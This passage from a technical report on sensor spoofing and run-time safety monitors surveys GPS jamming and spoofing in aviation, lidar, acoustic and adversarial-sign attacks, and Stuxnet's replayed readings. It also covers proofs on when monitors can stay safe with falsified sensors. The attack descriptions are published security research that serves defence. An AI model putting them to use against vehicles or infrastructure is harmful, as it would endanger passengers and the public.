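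False data can trigger a recovery when there is no emergency, as it did in both crashes. The more common worry is that it will keep the monitor from acting in a real emergency, as with the car and the wall. A recovery is safe only from the states for which engineers designed it. Pushing the nose down helps an aircraft that is close to stalling, but it can destroy one that is climbing normally at low altitude. Designers often count an unnecessary recovery as only a loss of availability, which is usually right for Auto GCAS but overlooks this danger.

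Under the redesign, which the FAA made mandatory in November 2020, MCAS compares both sensors and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than about 5.5 degrees. It also acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can no longer push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up with the control column.

Comparing two sensors can show that one of them is wrong, but not which one, and it shows nothing if both are wrong by the same amount. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* notes that sensors can agree and still be wrong, since several can suffer from the same problem. It also describes an enhanced angle-of-attack system from Boeing that checks each sensor against the phase of flight. The sensor's vane should move when the nose comes up at take-off and behave differently as the aircraft gathers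 speed. If it doesn't, the software withholds the sensor's data from other systems or substitutes a default value.

Airspeed, attitude and acceleration are physically related, so engineers are also studying whether an aircraft can estimate a doubtful measurement from others. An attacker would then have to falsify several measurements consistently, which is harder than falsifying one.

Boeing could let MCAS switch itself off because trained pilots can fly the aircraft without it. But if the monitor for an unverified main controller switches itself off when its sensors disagree, nothing restrains that controller. If the monitor triggers a recovery instead, the recovery controller may have to rely on the same doubtful data.

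## How sensor data is corrupted

False data can enter a system anywhere between the outside world and the monitor, and the entry point determines which checks can catch it. For example, a format check cannot detect a spoofed satellite signal, because the receiver works normally and sends the wrong position in a correctly formatted message. The table below sorts corruption by entry point. It assumes a careful attacker, so a less careful one would fail more of the checks.

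| Where the corruption enters | Example | Checks it passes | Checks that can catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signal disappears | Jamming of a satellite receiver | None that needs a measurement | A check for missing data |
| A false radio signal reaches the receiver | Spoofing of a satellite receiver | Format, range and timing | Comparison with inertial sensors or ground beacons |
| Sound, light or radio waves disturb the sensor | A laser aimed at a lidar (a laser range scanner) | Format, timing and often range | Comparison with a different type of sensor |
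| A pattern misleads an image model | An altered traffic sign | Every check on the camera and its data | A map, or a second way to recognise the object |
| Someone alters data on its way to the monitor | A replayed recording of normal readings | Format, range and consistency | Cryptographic signatures with time stamps |
| The attacker changes the world, and the sensor reports it truly | A traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet | All of them | None, because the data is true |

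### Lost signals

Satellite navigation signals are so weak when they reach a receiver that a small transmitter can overpower them. In 2012 a truck driver passing Newark Airport accidentally interfered with the GPS signals that the airport used to track departures, according to the U.S. Government Accountability Office's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* (2026).

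Crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems stop receiving a signal, according to the *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association.

Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, says some of them use spoofed signals. The U.S. Army placed powerful jammers around the edge of the range so that civil aircraft would lose GPS instead of following a false position, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026).

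### False radio signals

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. If it accepts false signals with different timing, it calculates a wrong position. IATA notes that this sometimes happens without warning in the cockpit. It considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming because crews find spoofing harder to detect.

In a 2012 field test at White Sands, Kerns, Shepard and colleagues used false GPS signals to take control of a small helicopter drone (*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing*, 2014). The signals misled the whole vehicle, not only its receiver, and the drone built up navigation errors from which it could not recover. The test used only one drone, so it does not establish a success rate, and newer receivers may be harder to fool. The researchers also analysed how an attacker could avoid an alarm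 by keeping the false position close enough to the other sensors' readings.

A less careful attacker will cause visible disagreements between sensors. IATA lists abnormal differences between airspeed and ground speed among the effects of interference. If an aircraft's airspeed is 240 knots and its receiver gives a ground speed of 100 knots, the implied headwind is 140 knots, which a consistency check could reject near the ground. A false position that drifts slowly would pass the same check, like the slowly growing range error in the previous section.

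Galileo, the European satellite system, has signed its navigation messages since 2025 so that receivers can check their origin. The signature covers the content of a message but not its arrival time, so it does not by itself stop an attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals after a delay.

### Interference with the sensor itself

The small gyroscopes in drones contain vibrating parts, which loud sound can disturb. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, tested 15 gyroscope models and found that sound disturbed seven of them. They then used sound to attack two drones in flight, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials.

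The disturbed gyroscopes' readings varied dozens of times more than usual, so a monitor could have detected the problem. But a recovery controller would also have needed the gyroscopes to keep the drone level, so detection alone would not have saved it.

Ultrasonic and radar sensors use echoes to measure distance. A false echo can make a sensor detect an obstacle that isn't there, and noise can hide a real one. Yan, Xu and Liu (2016), in *Can You Trust Autonomous Vehicles?*, showed such effects on a Tesla Model S, but the car was stationary.

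The best evidence on lidar comes from *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle at High Speed and Long Distance* (Sato and colleagues, 2025), which tested attacks on a moving car. The attack hid an object from the car's lidar as the car drove towards the object at 60 km/h, and the equipment worked from up to 110 m away. Sato and colleagues report a 96 per cent success rate at keeping the object hidden until the car was 20 m away. The attack also worked on recent lidars that mark their laser pulses to tell them apart from false ones.

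The 96 per cent figure counts hidden objects, not crashes. However, the braking car from the earlier sections needs about 28 m to stop from 60 km/h, including its 0.3 s delay, so if an object first appeared at 20 m, the car would hit it at about 10 m/s. Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle driven by widely used self-driving software, so their evidence is not limited to bench tests of a single sensor.

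### Patterns that mislead image models

A camera can record a scene correctly while the model that interprets the image gets it wrong. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to cause such a mistake. Checks on the camera and its data won't catch the mistake, because nothing is wrong with either. A monitor that relies on the same model to find obstacles or read signs will enforce the wrong safe set.

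*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that lights traffic signs with lamps that flicker too fast for people to notice. Many cameras record an image line by line, so the flicker appears as stripes across the sign. In tests on real equipment, the recognition model misclassified the sign in up to 94 per cent of frames as a vehicle passed it. That result concerns one model, whereas a complete car might also use a map or compare the sign with earlier frames.

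### Tampering on the way to the monitor

An attacker who controls the connection between a sensor and the monitor can falsify the readings without fooling the sensor. Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, used this approach against a protection system. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes a version that recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it raised the pressure in the centrifuges. The replayed readings were in range and agreed with one another because they had all been true when Stuxnet recorded them.

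A signed time stamp would expose such a recording, unless the attacker had taken over the computer that signs the data.

The text messages that pilots and air traffic controllers exchange have a similar weakness. According to GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), limits in authentication and encryption could let an attacker send a fraudulent message that cancels a flight's clearance. A recovery controller that accepted instructions over such a link would have the same weakness.

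### True reports of arranged conditions

In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars correctly detected the cones and stayed still. No check could have caught this, because the data contained no error. Al-Eryani's phones are a similar case, because they create a real load on a network and report it accurately.

This is the least dangerous entry in the table for a sound monitor. The monitor still has the true state, so its proof holds, and the attacker mostly restricts what the main controller can do. The attack is dangerous when the recovery action is itself harmful in the place where it happens. For example, an attacker can choose to make a car that always brakes for obstacles stop in a tunnel or on a level crossing.

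### Laboratory attacks and commercial vehicles

Critics of this research object that attacks that work in a laboratory often fail on the road. Many experiments test a model on still images or target a stationary sensor. The camera on a moving car records a sign from changing distances and angles, and the carmaker's software differs from the open models that researchers usually attack.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the first large measurement of physical adversarial attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks succeeded every time against certain functions of certain systems, but they did not carry over to other systems. The overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had suggested.

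The researchers traced much of the difference to memory. Many commercial systems store a detected sign until the car has passed its location, so an attacker has to hide a stop sign in every frame. If the car has 30 frames in which to detect the sign, and the attack works in each frame with an independent probability of 95 per cent, it hides the sign for the whole approach only $0.95^{30} \approx 21$ per cent of the time.

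The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that does not exist. If a false sign fools the model in only 5 per cent of frames, the model will detect it in at least one of the 30 frames about 79 per cent of the time, and the car will then keep it in memory. Real frames are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect, but they show that an attack's success rate per frame is a poor predictor of its success rate against a car.

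The objection is therefore right about many published numbers, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the threat. The lidar attack worked at 60 km/h, and some of the sign attacks worked perfectly on production vehicles. An attacker can choose a target on which the method works, whereas a safety argument has to cover every vehicle that uses the design. Airline crews already encounter satellite navigation spoofing in service, so laboratory evidence isn't needed to show that it is a threat.

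### GNSS interference in civil aviation

IATA collects flight data from more than 300 operators. Their aircraft recorded 28.1 losses of GPS per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The rate doubled between 2021 and 2024, then barely rose. The aircraft record these losses automatically, so the counts do not depend on crews filing reports. The counts cover only lost signals, and IATA is still developing a measure for spoofing.

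The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, when an aircraft is low and has little time to recover. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for backups to GPS, reports these figures in *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), its summary of an Aviation Week article. The summary also quotes an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times more often than crews report it, which would mean around 300,000 incidents a year, but it does not explain how the estimate was made.

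Counts of aircraft affected by GPS disruption can vary widely between services. During a brief episode over the North Sea on 9 November 2026, the tracking service Hexbird counted about 140 affected flights, according to LBC's *Russian warship suspected of jamming GPS on 140 flights off UK coast*. Another service, GPSwise, counted around 50 aircraft, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). About 40 of Hexbird's aircraft were in or near British-controlled airspace, yet the British air traffic control provider received no pilot reports of interference that day. Dutch controllers guided seven flights that had lost GPS into Schiphol, and all landed safely.

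IATA considers military forces the largest source of deliberate interference with civil aviation. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025) describes how six European states told the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 2025 that interference had affected almost 123,000 flights. Observers have historically attributed much of that interference to Russian sources. Airliners are often not the intended target, but a false signal affects every receiver that accepts it.

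Investigators often struggle to tell an attack from an accident. GAO describes interference at Denver International Airport in 2022 as an attack. NBAA (2026), the U.S. business aviation association, blames an unauthorised transmitter and mentions the case alongside stray signals from aircraft repair shops, which suggests an accident. Whatever the cause, the aircraft lost reliable navigation. GAO also reports that spoofing near Dallas in 2022 delayed more than 230 departures.

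In its full report, published in September 2026, GAO found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risks or the countermeasures. The FAA lacked a formal risk assessment for seven of the eight radio-dependent systems GAO examined, according to AVweb's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps*. The FAA also cannot detect all threats as they happen, so it investigates interference only after someone reports it. Officials told GAO that budget limits were a key reason. The Department of Transportation accepted all nine of GAO's recommendations.

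### False terrain warnings

Like Auto GCAS, an airliner's terrain warning system uses a stored terrain map. It looks up the terrain at the aircraft's position, which it gets from satellite navigation. If the flight path comes too close to the ground, the system sounds a "Pull up" warning, and the pilots have to fly the recovery themselves.

If the aircraft is over the sea but its false position is in the mountains, the terrain warning system may issue a needless instruction to climb. It may also give no warning as the aircraft descends towards a mountain, if the false position is over the sea. IATA lists both errors, along with a shifted terrain picture on the cockpit display.

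The same false position also reaches the navigation computer and the transmitter that reports the aircraft's position to air traffic controllers, so the crew may see a wrong route and a wrong terrain picture that agree with each other. In run-time assurance terms, the main controller and the monitor share a sensor. Some older warnings use a radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, and still work without satellite data. These warnings come later because the altimeter doesn't detect terrain ahead of the aircraft.

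Repeated false alarms also change how crews behave. The FAA's guide for pilots lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the possible effects of interference, according to the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide*. Writing for EASA, Franklin (2026) adds in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* that crews may not know at first whether the problem lies in their own aircraft or in the surrounding airspace. They then have to compare several navigation sources while their workload is rising.

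It is reasonable to distrust an unreliable alarm, so it is hard to train crews out of doing so. If crews hear 200 false warnings for each real one, a crew that assumes every warning is false will be right 99.5 per cent of the time, and each false alarm will seem to justify the habit. Checking a warning before acting on it also takes time. At 150 knots, an aircraft covers about 770 m in the ten seconds a crew might spend comparing instruments.

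Pilots can also switch off the warnings that depend on the map, which stops the false alarms but removes the protection while they are off. The receiver may remain unreliable after the aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found many cases in which a receiver took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. In that time, a flight could reach its descent with its terrain warnings still unreliable or still switched off.

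An attacker who causes enough false alarms may get people to disable a monitor that he could not have disabled himself. The designers of Auto GCAS also feared that people would disable it, so they ranked "do not interfere" above collision prevention. As a partial remedy, IATA recommends that air traffic controllers' computers compare each aircraft's reported pressure altitude, which does not depend on satellite signals, with the minimum safe altitude for the area.

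### The New Mexico air-ambulance crash

On 14 May 2026 a Beech C90 air ambulance struck a mountain near Lincoln, New Mexico, killing both pilots and two flight nurses. The U.S. military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. The flight had left Roswell shortly before midnight to collect a patient at Ruidoso, on a clear night with no moon. The following timeline comes from the *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates U.S. air accidents.

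- **00:00.** A controller told the crew that they were 1,000 feet above their assigned altitude. The pilot replied that they were correcting it, that they had lost GPS and that they needed a heading. The pilot first asked for an approach that relies on GPS, then changed to the instrument landing system, which uses radio beams from the ground.
- **00:05.** At the controller's request, a supervisor contacted the military to stop the jamming. Position broadcasts from the aircraft returned to normal by 00:07.
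- **00:08.** The crew reported Ruidoso in sight from about 31 miles away, and the controller cleared them to approach visually. The Capitan Mountains, which rise to 10,201 feet, lay between them and the airport.
- **00:10.** The supervisor told the military that it could resume jamming. The gaps in the position broadcasts returned, and the aircraft began to descend.
- **00:15.** The aircraft hit the mountain at about 9,950 feet.

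Jamming clearly disrupted the flight. Three other aircraft reported losing GPS, and one of them had trouble identifying a ground beacon. It is much less clear that jamming caused the crash. The FAA had warned pilots that the military would be jamming GPS, and the crew had chosen to fly by sight, which made them responsible for avoiding obstacles. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane’s GPS system before it crashed* (WTOP News, 2026) quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot, who told the Associated Press that losing GPS should not mean losing an aircraft, "so there's got to be more to it than that". Another former airline pilot, Steve Arroyo, pointed out that GPS allows an approach with narrower margins than older navigation aids do.

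The fallback, a ground-based approach, may also have been unavailable. The charts for both of the airport's instrument approaches prohibit their use without a local altimeter setting, and the automated weather station that normally supplies it was out of service. Unless the crew had another source for the setting, they would not have been allowed to fly the ground-based approach either, though the NTSB has not drawn that conclusion. Its preliminary report does not mention whether the aircraft had a terrain warning system or whether the crew received a warning.

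The NTSB's preliminary report records the GPS jamming but does not name a cause. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory goes further than this evidence, describing the report as the first in which the NTSB has held GPS jamming to be a factor. The Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin for government flights, says more cautiously that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation. According to AVweb, the NTSB had still not determined a probable cause in late September, and it expects to publish its final report in 2027.

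## When a monitor cannot tell a safe state from an unsafe one

Suppose the braking car from the earlier sections has two range sensors aimed at the same wall, and an attacker can falsify one of them. One sensor reads 30 m and the other 50 m. At 20 m/s the car needs 39.3 m to stop, so it cannot stop in time if the wall is 30 m away, but doesn't have to brake yet if the wall is 50 m away. Nobody can tell from the two readings alone which one is false, because the attacker can produce the same pair by adding 20 m to one sensor's reading when the wall is at 30 m, or by subtracting 20 m from the other's when the wall is at 50 m.

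A third range sensor solves the problem as long as the attacker still controls only one, because the other two will agree and the monitor can use their reading. An attacker who controls two of the three can make them agree on a false distance, which the monitor will then use. To outvote $q$ false sensors, the car needs at least $2q + 1$ sensors that measure the distance, so outvoting two takes five. With only $2q$, the false half can agree on one distance while the other half agrees on another.

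### Sensors that measure different things

Few vehicles carry five copies of one sensor. They carry several kinds, and physics sometimes lets one kind stand in for another. Control engineers usually study this with a linear model:

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + a_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at time step $k$, $u_k$ the command and $y_k$ the list of measurements. The matrix $A$ describes how the state changes by itself, $B$ the effect of the command, and $C$ what each sensor measures. The attacker adds $a_k$, which is zero for the sensors he does not control and can take any value for the others.

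A system is observable if a long enough record of true measurements fits only one state. For a car whose state is its distance from the wall and its speed, a range sensor alone is enough, because the rate at which the range falls gives the speed, but a speed sensor alone would leave the distance unknown. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, call a system $s$-sparse observable if it stays observable after losing any $s$ sensors.

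It might seem that $q$ false sensors call for $q$-sparse observability, since the monitor could discard the false ones and use the rest. But the monitor doesn't know which ones to discard. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved that the state has to survive the removal of $2q$ sensors. They express this through the difference $z$ between two possible states. Anyone can recover the state from $T$ steps of measurements, despite $q$ false sensors, if and only if

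$$|\,\mathrm{supp}(Cz) \cup \mathrm{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \mathrm{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\,| > 2q \quad \text{for every } z \ne 0.$$

The support, $\mathrm{supp}$, is the set of sensors on which the difference shows at a given step. Every difference must therefore show on more than $2q$ sensors, counted across all the steps. If it shows on $2q$ or fewer, the attacker can falsify half of them, and the record then fits two explanations, each with at most $q$ false sensors. Further measurements can bring in new sensors only until the number of steps equals the number of state variables.

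Adding a speed sensor doesn't help the car with two range sensors, because a speed sensor can't detect a constant error in range. A 20 m difference in distance still shows on only two of the car's three sensors, which is not more than $2q$ when $q = 1$.

Detecting an attack requires weaker conditions than recovering the true state despite it. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, note that $s$-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient for detecting any attack on $s$ sensors. If two range sensors disagree, a monitor can tell that one is wrong but not which one. The same is true of the two angle-of-attack sensors on the redesigned 737 MAX.

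Fawzi and colleagues also proved that no system can correct errors in half or more of its sensors, and that almost all systems can correct any number below half. The second result is for systems whose matrices are chosen at random, so engineered systems can be exceptions. Fawzi and colleagues simulated a standard model of a power grid with 35 sensors, for which the general limit would be 17 false ones. Only one sensor measured a generator's rotor angle directly, and without it the state was not observable. An attacker who falsified that sensor could have prevented recovery of the state even if the other 34 were correct, so the researchers assumed that it was secure. Their method then recovered the state in every run with up to four false sensors and in more than 90 per cent of runs with up to 12. They picked the false sensors at random, so an attacker who chose them deliberately could make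 the method fail more often.

If the condition is met, an answer exists, but a computer may not be able to find it in time. The exact method searches for the smallest set of false sensors that explains the data. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every large system. Fawzi and colleagues used a faster approximation, which can fail in cases the exact method would solve.

### The theorem for run-time assurance

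Al-Eryani's preprint connects these results on state estimation to the run-time assurance guarantee. His example is a mobile network with six cells in a ring, where a learned controller manages the load. The state is each cell's deviation from its target load, on a scale where 1 means overload. When one cell sheds load, that load moves to its neighbours. The monitor reads eight channels, six from phones' reports and two from counters inside the network's own equipment.

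The attacker chooses up to $q$ channels, keeps the same ones throughout, and writes any values he likes on them. He also influences the main controller. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor can guarantee safety against every such attack, whatever the main controller does, if and only if the system is $2q$-sparse observable. The theorem has five conditions:

- The system is linear, and the monitor has an exact model of it.
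- The measurements contain no noise apart from the attack.
- The switch to the recovery controller takes no time.
- The monitor may take over only after the state has left the trigger set.
- The main controller is powerful enough to drive the system into the danger that the attacker hides.

The fourth condition matters most because the theorem is about having safety and availability together. Without it, a monitor could keep the system safe under any attack by taking over whenever the state was even slightly uncertain, or by never letting the main controller act.

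The fifth condition failed in five of the 14 configurations Al-Eryani tried. When he gave the six-cell ring only one or two actuators, the main controller could not reach the hidden danger, but with three or more it could. Where the condition fails, the theorem does not prove that an attack exists, which is reassuring but does not prove that the system is safe.

### Two trajectories with identical measurements

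In one half of the proof, the system is $2q$-sparse observable, so the monitor can work out the true state despite the attack and the ordinary safety argument applies.

For the other half, Al-Eryani constructs an attack. If the system is not $2q$-sparse observable, some difference $z$ between two states shows on at most $2q$ channels, however long anyone watches. Split those channels into two groups, $\Gamma_1$ and $\Gamma_2$, of at most $q$ each, and let the attacker control $\Gamma_1$. Take a harmless trajectory $x_k^{\text{safe}}$ that never leaves the trigger set. The compromised main controller instead drives the system along

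$$x_k = x_k^{\text{safe}} + \alpha A^k z,$$

with the number $\alpha$ large enough to take it out of the safe set. Meanwhile the attacker adds $-\alpha CA^k z$ to the channels in $\Gamma_1$, which cancels every trace of the difference there.

| Channels | Reading | If the system is in danger | If the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Gamma_1$ | Matches the safe trajectory | False | True |
| $\Gamma_2$ | Matches the dangerous trajectory | True | False |
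| All others | Matches both | True | True |

Both explanations need at most $q$ false channels, so the monitor can't rule out either. With the two range sensors, $\Gamma_1$ is the sensor that reads 50 m and $\Gamma_2$ is the one that reads 30 m.

Under this attack, any monitor that reads only these channels receives the same data in both cases, so it must take over in both or in neither, however much computing power it has and however well its detector is trained. If it takes over in both, it interrupts a main controller that was working correctly.

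The attacker does need a very accurate model of the system. When his model was off by 1 per cent, his cancellation left traces on other channels that revealed the attack in 92 per cent of Al-Eryani's trials, and an error of 0.5 per cent still revealed it in 76 per cent. Designers shouldn't rely on such errors, because a patient attacker can improve his model, and the attack on the two range sensors needs hardly any model.

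### What safety depends on

A monitor needs only enough information about the state to determine whether the system is safe. Suppose that a state is safe if no entry of $Hx$ exceeds $x_{\max}$ in size, or $\|Hx\|_\infty \le x_{\max}$, where the matrix $H$ picks out the quantities that matter for safety. Two states with the same $Hx$ are then equally safe, so the monitor doesn't need to distinguish them. Al-Eryani's second theorem therefore replaces $2q$-sparse observability with a weaker requirement: after the removal of any $2q$ channels, any two states that the remaining channels cannot distinguish must have the same $Hx$.

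Tan and colleagues proved a closely related condition for safety filters in 2024. Their example is a vehicle on a flat surface, with two sensors for each coordinate of its position and two for each component of its velocity. An attacker who falsifies one position sensor makes the position ambiguous, because a fixed offset in position shows on only two sensors. The attacker can't make the velocity ambiguous, because a difference in velocity shows on the two velocity sensors and also on the two position sensors, whose readings would change at a different rate. The vehicle can therefore always obey a speed limit under this attack, but it may not be able to stay inside a fence.

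Al-Eryani measured the effect on his six-cell ring by changing the definition of safety and leaving the sensors as they were.

| Safety condition | False channels the system tolerates |
|---|---|
| No cell is overloaded | 1 |
| One particular cell is not overloaded | 2 |
| Two cells on opposite sides of the ring are not overloaded | 2 |
| Three cells, adjacent or alternating, are not overloaded | 1 |
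| The total load stays within a limit | 3 |

He then repeated the comparison on 32 simulated networks of different shapes. Limiting only the total load raised the tolerable number in 78 per cent of them, and protecting only one cell raised it in 56 per cent. In networks shaped like a one-way chain, neither change helped.

These gains matter only if the narrower condition is all that safety requires. A network's total load can be normal while one cell is badly overloaded and its neighbour is nearly idle. The braking car gains nothing because its safety depends on the distance that the attacker hides. If the car only had to obey a speed limit, two range sensors and a speed sensor would be enough to tolerate one false reading.

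### Channels the attacker cannot reach

So far the attacker could pick any channels. In the mobile network, though, an attacker who owns phones can't write values into a counter inside a base station, so the monitor only has to allow for false values on the six phone channels.

With two trusted counters, this made no difference, and the system tolerated one false channel. With three, it tolerated the falsification of all six phone channels, because the three counters determine the state by themselves and the monitor can ignore the phones. (The preprint's abstract describes a rise from two to six, where two is the number for three counters when the attacker may also falsify the counters.) A fourth and fifth counter added nothing against an attacker restricted to phones, since he had no more channels to falsify.

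The position of the counters matters as much as their number. Two counters in adjacent cells did better than two on opposite sides of the ring. On a symmetric ring, some patterns of load are zero in two opposite cells, so counters in those cells miss them. Two counters were enough to determine the state when Al-Eryani had an algorithm choose their positions. The jump between two and three counters therefore depended partly on where he had put the first two. He warns against turning this into a rule, because another network could favour a different arrangement.

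For a vehicle, the designer first has to show that a sensor is out of the attacker's reach, which is harder than the calculation. The previous section described attacks on satellite receivers, lidars, radars, cameras and gyroscopes. If the attacker can move a reading by only a limited amount, the designer can still partly trust the sensor by treating that amount as extra noise. Al-Eryani's ring tolerated a shift of about 0.13 on every phone channel at once but not a shift of 1.

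A monitor with no trusted channel has no protection of this kind. Al-Eryani built such a monitor, which scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent was wrong, its trust score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. Under the attack with two trajectories, every agent drew the correct conclusion from false data, no score fell below 0.48, and the network went into overload. The same weakness would affect drones that check one another's position reports if a single transmitter spoofed them all.

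### The price of acting on every possible state

A monitor that can't identify the true state can still list every state that fits its data. For the car with two range sensors and at most one false reading, the list contains 30 m and 50 m. The monitor can take over as soon as any state on the list lies outside the trigger set. The true state is always on the list, so a monitor that follows this rule never misses a real danger.

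Al-Eryani ran five monitors against the same attack, without noise. The peak column shows the largest load deviation in any cell, and a value above 1 is an overload.

| Monitor | Peak | Recovery controller takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one possible state, and the attacker decides which | 52.9 | Never |
| Fits one state to all the data by least squares | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Takes over as soon as the data are ambiguous | 0.228 | Step 5 |
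| Takes over if any possible state is outside the trigger set | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| The same, but using out-of-date estimates | 18.5 | Step 18 |

The monitor that acted on every possible state kept the network safe and let the main controller run eight steps longer than the monitor that stopped it at the first ambiguity. The least-squares monitor also kept the network safe and let the main controller run one step longer still, but it does not guarantee safety. These results come from a single attack, which Al-Eryani did not design to defeat least squares.

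The last row shows a mistake that would be easy to make on a vehicle, which is to treat an old state as the current one. The monitor needs several steps of measurements to work out the state, and the result is the state at the start of that period, so the monitor has to project it forward to the present. A car that collects half a second of readings at 20 m/s moves 10 m closer to the wall in that time, which is more than its 5.7 m margin.

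A monitor that guards against every possible state keeps the car safe but lets an attacker trigger the switch to the recovery controller. Suppose the car brakes whenever either range sensor reads 45 m or less. An attacker who makes one sensor read 20 m too long achieves nothing, because the other still triggers the brakes on time. If he makes it read 20 m too short, the car brakes with 65 m to go and stops 25.7 m from the wall. He can also stop the car anywhere on an empty road by making one sensor read 45 m. Below the $2q$ threshold, no monitor that keeps the car safe can prevent this, because a false alarm and a real danger produce the same data.

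### With noise in the measurements

Sensor noise turns the yes-or-no condition into a matter of degree, because a difference between two states may appear on enough channels but be too small to distinguish from the noise. Al-Eryani measures how detectable such differences are with a margin, $\gamma$, which is the smallest change that a one-unit change in the safety output $Hx$ can cause in the measurements that remain after the worst-case removal of $2q$ channels.

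Suppose that the noise over the monitor's observation period never exceeds $\bar{v}$ in total. Two states that both fit the data can then differ by a trace of at most $2\bar{v}$ on the channels that neither explanation calls false. Their safety outputs can therefore differ by at most $2\bar{v}/\gamma$. Let the monitor trigger when any possible output reaches $\tau$, and suppose the designer wants the main controller left alone while the true output is below a smaller value $\tau_0$. The spread has to fit between the two, so

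$$\gamma \ge \frac{2\bar{v}}{\tau - \tau_0}.$$

In Al-Eryani's example, $\gamma = 0.913$, $\tau = 0.30$ and $\tau_0 = 0.20$. Noise of 0.03 spreads the possible outputs over 0.066, which fits into the gap of 0.10 between $\tau_0$ and $\tau$. The spread fits as long as the noise is no more than about 0.046. With noise of 0.1 the spread is 0.219, and the monitor may then take over while the true output is well below 0.20.

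The inequality matters only for availability. The monitor never misses a real danger, even when $\gamma$ is zero, because the true state is always among those it checks. This guarantee holds only if the noise stays within its bound and the attacker stays within budget.

The margin also guards against overestimating how many false channels a system tolerates. Al-Eryani fitted a model to 400 samples of the network's own data, with an error of about 0.14 per cent. With this model, the yes-or-no test gave a tolerance of three false channels, when the true number was one. Some differences are invisible on a perfectly symmetric ring, but the small errors in the fitted model made them look faintly visible. The margin hardly changed, and requiring a margin of at least 0.001 gave the right answer. Engineers almost always fit a vehicle's model to data, so a claim that a vehicle tolerates two false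 sensors means little unless it also states the minimum margin.

### Whether the recovery controller can act

A recovery controller that takes over in time can still fail if it reads the same false data. Al-Eryani proves when the monitor hands over control but assumes that the recovery works from there. That assumption is open to doubt, because Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a controller can bring a linear system to its target quickly enough despite any $q$ false sensors, then the sensor data must be good enough to recover the state. A recovery controller that has to steer back to a particular point therefore needs sensor data about as good as a monitor needs to identify the true state. Full braking needs much less information, because it is the right response whether the wall is 30 m or 50 m away.

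The recovery controller can also be too weak. Al-Eryani simulated the attacker described in earlier sections, whose phones create real load. The monitor worked correctly throughout, but the recovery controller kept the network safe against two extra sessions per time period and not against five, because it could not shed load fast enough.

A safety filter faces the same problem at every step, because it needs one command that is safe for every possible state. Tan, Sundar and colleagues built such a filter and flew it on a drone (*Secure Safety Filter*, 2025). The drone had to stay inside a square 6 m across and received two copies of each position and velocity measurement. The researchers falsified one copy of the position measurement along one axis in four ways: fixing it at a constant value, adding noise, scaling it down and shifting it by 1.5 m. With an ordinary safety filter, every attack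 except the noise drove the drone out of the square. When the researchers switched on the new filter, the drone returned to the square and continued its route, although it kept further from one edge during the shift attack.

The flights show that the calculation can run on board a real drone, but they are weaker evidence about real attacks. Separate sensors would disagree even without an attack, but the second set of measurements was a copy of the first, so the two differed only under attack. The researchers also injected the false values in software on a separate computer, so the flight controller that stabilised the drone kept its own clean estimates. A spoofed satellite signal or a disturbed gyroscope would have corrupted those estimates too.

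The guarantee assumes that there is always a command that is safe for every possible state. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) shows that one exists if the system is $2s$-sparse observable, where $s$ is the number of false sensors, but that this is hard to establish beforehand if the system is only $s$-sparse observable. The drone was only $s$-sparse observable, and when its filter found no such command, it made the drone stop and hover. This works well for a drone inside a fence, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't hover.

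### From a simulated network to a vehicle

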